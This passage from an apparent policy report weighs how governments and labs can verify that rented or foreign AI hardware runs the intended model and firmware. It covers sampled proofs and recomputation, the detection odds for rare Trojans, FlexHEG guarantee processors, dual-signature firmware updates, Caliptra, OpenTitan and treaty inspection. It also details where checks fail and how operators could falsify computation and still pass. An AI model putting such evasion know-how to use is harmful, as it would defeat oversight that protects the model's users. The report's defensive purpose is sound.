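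A proof also covers only the model that the operator turned into equations, normally a version that uses whole numbers. It therefore applies to the answers customers received only if the operator served them that version. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same top token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests.

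A proof can cover less than its name suggests. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, FlashProve's default setting checks only one token per proof, and it accepts an answer that the operator cut short as if the model had ended it there.

Sampled proofs take less computation than full proofs but, like other forms of sampling, can miss a fault. In Lim and Yong's test on the 70-billion-parameter model, the auditor chose three parts at random out of 161, and the operator always had to prove the first and last parts as well. A single false part had a 1.9 per cent chance of being among the three. Raising the chance of finding it to 95 per cent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

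*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples the floating-point computation that the operator actually ran and keeps the weights hidden. At the default settings, an operator could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes operators that do the full computation and then make small changes to the text, as a government that wanted to alter a few answers would do.

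### Cost, coverage and weights

| Method | Extra cost | What it covers | Does the checker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | One pass over each sampled answer, perhaps ten times slower in emulation | Every number in the sampled answers | Yes |
| Freivalds' check | A small share of the original work, plus moving the results of every layer | Matrix products | Yes, or values computed from them in advance |
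| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass over each sampled answer | The model's internal state | Yes |
| Token-DiFR | One pass over each sampled answer, with a shared seed | The model and its choice of tokens, over hundreds of tokens or more | Yes |
| Full proof | Tens of times the original work | The whole-number version of the model | No |
| Sampled proof | Less than a full proof, depending on the sample | The sampled parts | No |

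The laboratory should probably use Token-DiFR for routine checks, because it puts almost no burden on the operator. For suspicious answers, it should probably use exact recomputation. It should do the checking itself, since an outside auditor would need a copy of the weights and could leak them. The ministry can do the same if it runs an open model. If it runs a closed one, it depends on the developer to supply proofs or to let somebody with the weights do the checking.

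### What the checks miss

A Trojan that does nothing until a rare trigger appears can escape any method that checks only a sample of answers. If it alters one answer in a million, the ministry needs to check about three million answers for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A full proof of every answer would catch the Trojan the first time it altered one, but would take tens of times as much computation as running the model.

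None of these methods detects leaks. An operator can copy every prompt and still return the right answers, and a chip with a weakened random-number generator can multiply matrices correctly. Protecting secrets still depends on encryption, attestation and control of the building.

Recomputation also misses a fault that both machines share, such as an altered Nvidia library installed on both the ministry's accelerators and its checking computer. Even Cankaya's emulator has a small weakness of this kind, because it takes the values of some functions, such as exponentials, from tables of what Nvidia chips returned. It would therefore copy a fault already in those chips. But the recorded values differed from the correct ones by at most two units in the last binary digit, which leaves little room for sabotage.

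A mismatch does not show which machine was wrong or whether the error was deliberate. The ministry could repeat the computation on a third machine and see which result it matches. Errors that keep appearing for one kind of document would suggest sabotage more than failing memory, but somebody may have acted on the answer before these checks are finished.

Checking the computation does not protect against a cut-off. A supplier that has never altered an answer can still withdraw the service, and a computer that can recompute a few thousand answers a day cannot replace the data centre.

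### A checker from another vendor

The best protection against shared faults is to buy the checking computer from a different vendor and install software from a different source. A Trojan in Nvidia's circuits will not be in a processor from AMD or Intel. But all three companies are American, so a buyer that is more worried about the US government than about Nvidia might prefer a Chinese processor, or an old one bought second-hand before anyone knew it would be used for checking.

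The buyer doesn't have to trust the second vendor completely, because a planted flaw gets a false answer past the check only if the other vendor's machine produces the same false answer. An American accelerator and a Chinese checker are a good pair, since the two governments are unlikely to cooperate. A second supplier does raise the risk of espionage, so the ministry should keep the checker, which handles the same documents, off every outside network.

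The checks need very little hardware. Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This sample gives a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in 1,000. Based on the operation count, three large server processors could do the work. Imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten, so the ministry would need 30 or more processors to check 10,000 accelerators. It could afford to buy these anonymously from several dealers and take some of them apart.

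## Chips that neither seller nor buyer controls alone

A checking computer can show the ministry that an answer is wrong, but it cannot stop the vendor from signing firmware that produces wrong answers. It also does not help the exporting state, which wants evidence that the chips are still in the ministry's building and doing only what the export licence allows. The ministry wants evidence that nobody abroad can switch its chips off or change what they do.

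A single chip could largely meet both aims. It could report its location and how much work it has done, in a form the exporter can verify, and still accept no new firmware without the ministry's agreement. These aims conflict when the exporter also wants the chip to stop if somebody breaks the rules, because whoever decides when it stops can halt the ministry's work. An exporter that only collects evidence can still respond to a violation by refusing the next shipment.

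### Proposals since 2024

Two American reports made the early case for controls inside chips in January 2024. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues. The RAND report looks for technical features that could exempt a chip from export controls. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and data traffic, and that extra logic could cap those counts at a level set by a licence. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can reach them. *Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into wide use.

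Proposals in 2025 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, were designed to protect the chip's owner as well. A FlexHEG puts the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which monitors what goes in and out. The processor signs statements such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train" without revealing anything else about the model. The design would be open to inspection, and either the owner alone or a group of states could set its rules.

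*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which sets out the proposal, warns that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". It adds that a chip searching software for flaws cannot determine whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. Retrofitting existing machines could take two to four years if it proved easy.

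Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones a treaty would need most, such as trustworthy counting of operations inside the chip, were the least ready.

### One firmware update, two signatures

Suppose version 7 of an accelerator's firmware has a flaw that lets attackers read its memory, and the vendor has written version 8 to fix it. The chip's fuses, which nobody can reset, hold the hashes of two public keys, the vendor's and the ministry's. The update then goes like this:

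1. The vendor publishes the source code of version 8, builds the firmware from it and signs the result.
2. The ministry's engineers read the changes, build the firmware themselves and check that their copy is identical. They try it on a few machines that carry a separate test key.
3. The ministry signs version 8 with its own key, which it keeps on an offline computer.
4. The chip checks both signatures, and checks that the version number is no lower than a counter in its fuses. If any check fails, it refuses to load the firmware.
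5. When version 8 has run well for a while, staff raise the counter so that nobody can bring back version 7.

If the ministry refuses to sign, the vendor cannot force the update, and the ministry's chips keep running version 7 and stay vulnerable. But attestation would show which version the chips are running, so the developer of a closed model could withhold the model's decryption key until the ministry updates.

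If the vendor refuses to sign, the ministry is also stuck with version 7. Its engineers might be able to write their own fix, but the chip would reject it without the vendor's signature, so the ministry could only isolate the machines. Requiring a second signature therefore stops the vendor from changing the firmware alone, but the vendor can still withhold a fix.

Some FlexHEG designs would make updates compulsory, because owners could otherwise avoid new rules by not updating. Each version would expire after, say, three months. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state which had bypassed the rules on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign either a new version or an extension of the current one. They suggest requiring fewer signatures for an extension than for a new version. But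 a state could then publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres.

| Who must sign | Can the vendor change the firmware alone? | Can the vendor stop the chips by refusing to sign? | Can the ministry stay on version 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor only, no expiry | Yes, if somebody installs it | No | Yes |
| Both, no expiry | No | No | Yes |
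| Both, and both must extend an expiring version | No | Yes | Until it expires |
| Both, but either can extend an expiring version | No | No | Yes |
| Any two of vendor, ministry and a third party, for updates and extensions | No | Only if the third party refuses too | After expiry, only if one of the others agrees |

If k of n keyholders must sign a version, any k of them can approve a harmful one, and any n − k + 1 can block a good one. In an invented example, each keyholder has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful version and the same chance of refusing a good one.

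| Signatures needed | Chance that a harmful version passes | Chance that a security fix is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three signatures looks best on these numbers, but it depends on finding a third party that neither side controls. If the vendor and the third party answer to the same government, they can outvote the ministry on its own chips. A ministry that mostly fears interference would do better with a scheme that requires both its own signature and the vendor's and has no expiry date.

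### Why a limit is also a switch

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes licences for the computation that AI agents use, and treats whoever controls the key that signs those licences as holding the power to govern. That is right, and it applies to any chip that needs fresh permission to run, even if the stated purpose is only to limit very large training runs. The paper's design would build into the chip a maximum that no licence could exceed. The ministry would also want a guaranteed minimum.

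Aarne and Petrie propose that a chip whose permission has expired should fall back to a basic set of allowed uses that no later rule could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. That might be enough for a ministry that only translates documents. But they expect this to be very hard to build in early versions, and if the fallback firmware had a security flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation. It is also hard to decide how much the fallback should allow. A generous limit does little for the exporter, while a strict one leaves the ministry not much better off than with a disabled chip.

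A simpler option is to leave enforcement out of the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that chips that only verify would give states no coercive power they do not already have. This slightly understates the leverage an exporter would gain from the chips' reports, but that leverage is much weaker than the power to stop the chips from working.

Buyers may reject even a jointly controlled chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, compares controls inside chips to those in the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the jet, partly because of American control through its software. CSIS prefers voluntary checks that earn trusted buyers easier access. A chip with two signatures and no expiry would suit this arrangement, because the ministry would lose only its easier access if it stopped reporting.

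### Putting the buyer's key in the chip

Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, already includes the second signature. Microsoft founded the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, and chipmakers can build the design into processors, accelerators and storage drives. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group, requires both the vendor and the owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. Both also sign a list of the chip's other firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*.

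If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, the chip will not start without that owner's signature. If they are blank, the chip takes the owner's key from the firmware image it receives, so anyone with a vendor-signed image could add a key and act as the owner. The ministry would need to burn a hash of its own key into the fuses before relying on this protection.

Caliptra also gives some protection against a vendor that has kept a copy of a chip's secret. As the chip's owner, the ministry can have the chip burn new random numbers into its fuses and derive a new identity key from them. Someone who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot work out the new key. The ministry records that key and from then on trusts only that key. An impostor with the factory secret could offer a false key during the recording, so the ministry should do it over a direct cable in its own locked room.

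OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, lets a buyer replace the seller's keys. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes the steps. The seller unlocks the chip and signs the buyer's public keys. The chip checks that signature and creates a new secret for the buyer. Once the buyer's code has started successfully, the chip disables the seller's keys. The manufacturer cannot unlock a chip that somebody else owns, but it still signs the first layer of updatable code, which runs before the buyer's code and checks it. A manufacturer can also sell a version whose owner cannot be changed, so the ministry should ask which version it is getting.

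The laboratory gains much less from this, because the cloud company owns the rented machines and so holds the second signature. That helps the laboratory only if the cloud company would resist an update that the vendor's government wanted, which is more likely if the company answers to a different government.

### Public logs and identical builds

When the ministry signs version 8, it also wants to know whether other customers are getting the same version 8. It can check this with a transparency log, a public list where the vendor enters the hash of every version it signs and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash depends on every entry. To prove that a version is in a log of n entries, the vendor needs to supply only about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Web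 browsers use such logs to catch false website certificates.

If the chip rejects firmware without proof that it is in the public log, the vendor can no longer secretly give the ministry a special version. The log's operator could still show the ministry one list and everyone else another, so buyers need to compare the log's final hash with each other. They also can't learn what the firmware does from its log entry.

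In addition to the log of the vendor's releases, a chip can keep its own record of the firmware it has run. Caliptra keeps a running hash of every firmware change since the chip was last switched on. If version B turns out to be malicious, the ministry can tell whether a chip went straight from A to C or ran B in between. The record resets when the chip loses power, so the ministry should collect it regularly.

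A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. This stops a vendor from publishing clean code and signing something else. Many ordinary programs fail this test for innocent reasons, such as a date stamp that the compiler inserts. Britain's Huawei centre struggled with this problem for years. Engineers can remove the signature before comparing the files, so the vendor does not have to share its private key. Identical builds do not help if nobody notices a flaw in the published code, or if everyone's compiler inserts the same flaw.

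### Whether the silicon matches

Open firmware and an open design do not prove that the factory built what the designers published, but an open root of trust reduces the area inspectors would need to check. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, so one microscope working at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved would photograph it in about nine hours, compared with three and a half years for a whole H100. The inspectors would also need the chipmaker's layout files, because the public design describes the logic and each company creates its own physical layout from it.

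Even a perfect match would leave the rest of the accelerator unchecked. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that a management processor inside Nvidia's GPUs has access to everything in the GPU. A Trojan in that processor could leak data while the root of trust kept working correctly.

Outside experts have tested OpenTitan chips for weaknesses. In *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes testing engineering samples and production chips under strong attacks, together with design teams from Google, the non-profit lowRISC and the manufacturer Nuvoton. The teams strengthened the design as a result. This is good evidence about the chips' resistance to attackers, but the teams did not look for circuits that the factory might have added.

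A sealed enclosure protects the exporter from an owner who wants to bypass the rules, but it also prevents the owner from looking inside, which is a serious drawback for a ministry worried about Trojans. The ministry would have to inspect randomly chosen chips before they were sealed, or have the right to open a share of them afterwards. If the enclosure destroys the chip when someone tampers with it, the ministry also has to worry that somebody could trigger that response remotely. The FlexHEG design would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that no message could set it off.

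### What buyers can get today

| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Root of trust with an owner's key | OpenTitan is on sale in Chromebooks, and Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to Caliptra for cloud or server chips |
| Transparency logs and reproducible builds | In use for some software, but not standard for accelerator firmware |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small encryption devices, but not adapted to accelerators, which produce far more heat |
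| Guarantee processor | A partial prototype that relies on power measurements |
| Firmware approval by several states, and a guaranteed minimum of use | Proposals |

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that OpenTitan took seven years of work to reach shops, and a laptop's security chip is much simpler than an accelerator. Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, but the ministry cannot assume from this that a particular accelerator contains it, or that the ministry may burn in its own key. It should get both points written into the contract.

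Large cloud companies have obtained something close to shared control over the firmware of the chips they buy, because they buy huge numbers of them and also design their own. The Caliptra specification calls the owner's control over moving between firmware versions "a critical capability for hyperscalers". Sharing control also benefits vendors. A thief who stole the vendor's key could not use it alone to take over customers' chips, and a vendor that cannot secretly alter a foreign customer's firmware can better reassure that customer about orders from the US government.

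A single ministry has far less bargaining power than Microsoft, but several governments buying together might have enough. They would still have little say over the design. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute to it, but major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of the four founding companies, all American.

### Inspection between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models, but they probably couldn't find an inspector both would trust with full access. Guarantee processors could replace the inspector by counting the operations in a run and reporting only whether it stayed under the limit.

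Because chips pass work back and forth, a simple count can include the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne would instead have each message carry a list of how many operations each chip has performed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

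Both states would also have to trust the guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing observers from each side in the factories and testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If somebody had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works better against a secret training run, which needs many altered chips, than against the theft of a model, which may need only one. Aarne and Petrie also propose sending devices to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a bad batch to a chosen buyer.

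Ansari thinks it is unrealistic to demand hardware that no state can break, and prefers the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on making tampering evident. That standard would be a poor defence against sabotage in a crisis, because the ministry might discover the tampering only afterwards. It suits a treaty better, because large-scale cheating takes time and the other side can respond.

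Inspection would miss chips that a state made in secret, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees. A state with its own chip factories could also leave the agreement by making ordinary chips again. A simple model from the FlexHEG work suggests that an agreement could still hold if cheating gave a state no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and neither side valued victory much above the existing balance of power. Nobody can measure these quantities with any confidence, and governments would probably disagree about all of them.

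A suspicious state might refuse any design from abroad, even an open one. People have long suspected the NSA, for example, of weakening public encryption standards in ways that were hard to see. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each accelerator two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and letting nothing out unless the two agree. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security parts from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. The two processors would be hard to combine, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around them.

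The ministry could benefit from a chip like this without belonging to either bloc, because each processor would block a backdoor in the other as long as the blocs did not collude. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor give a different output. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent that, if the ministry could find a third manufacturer independent of both blocs.
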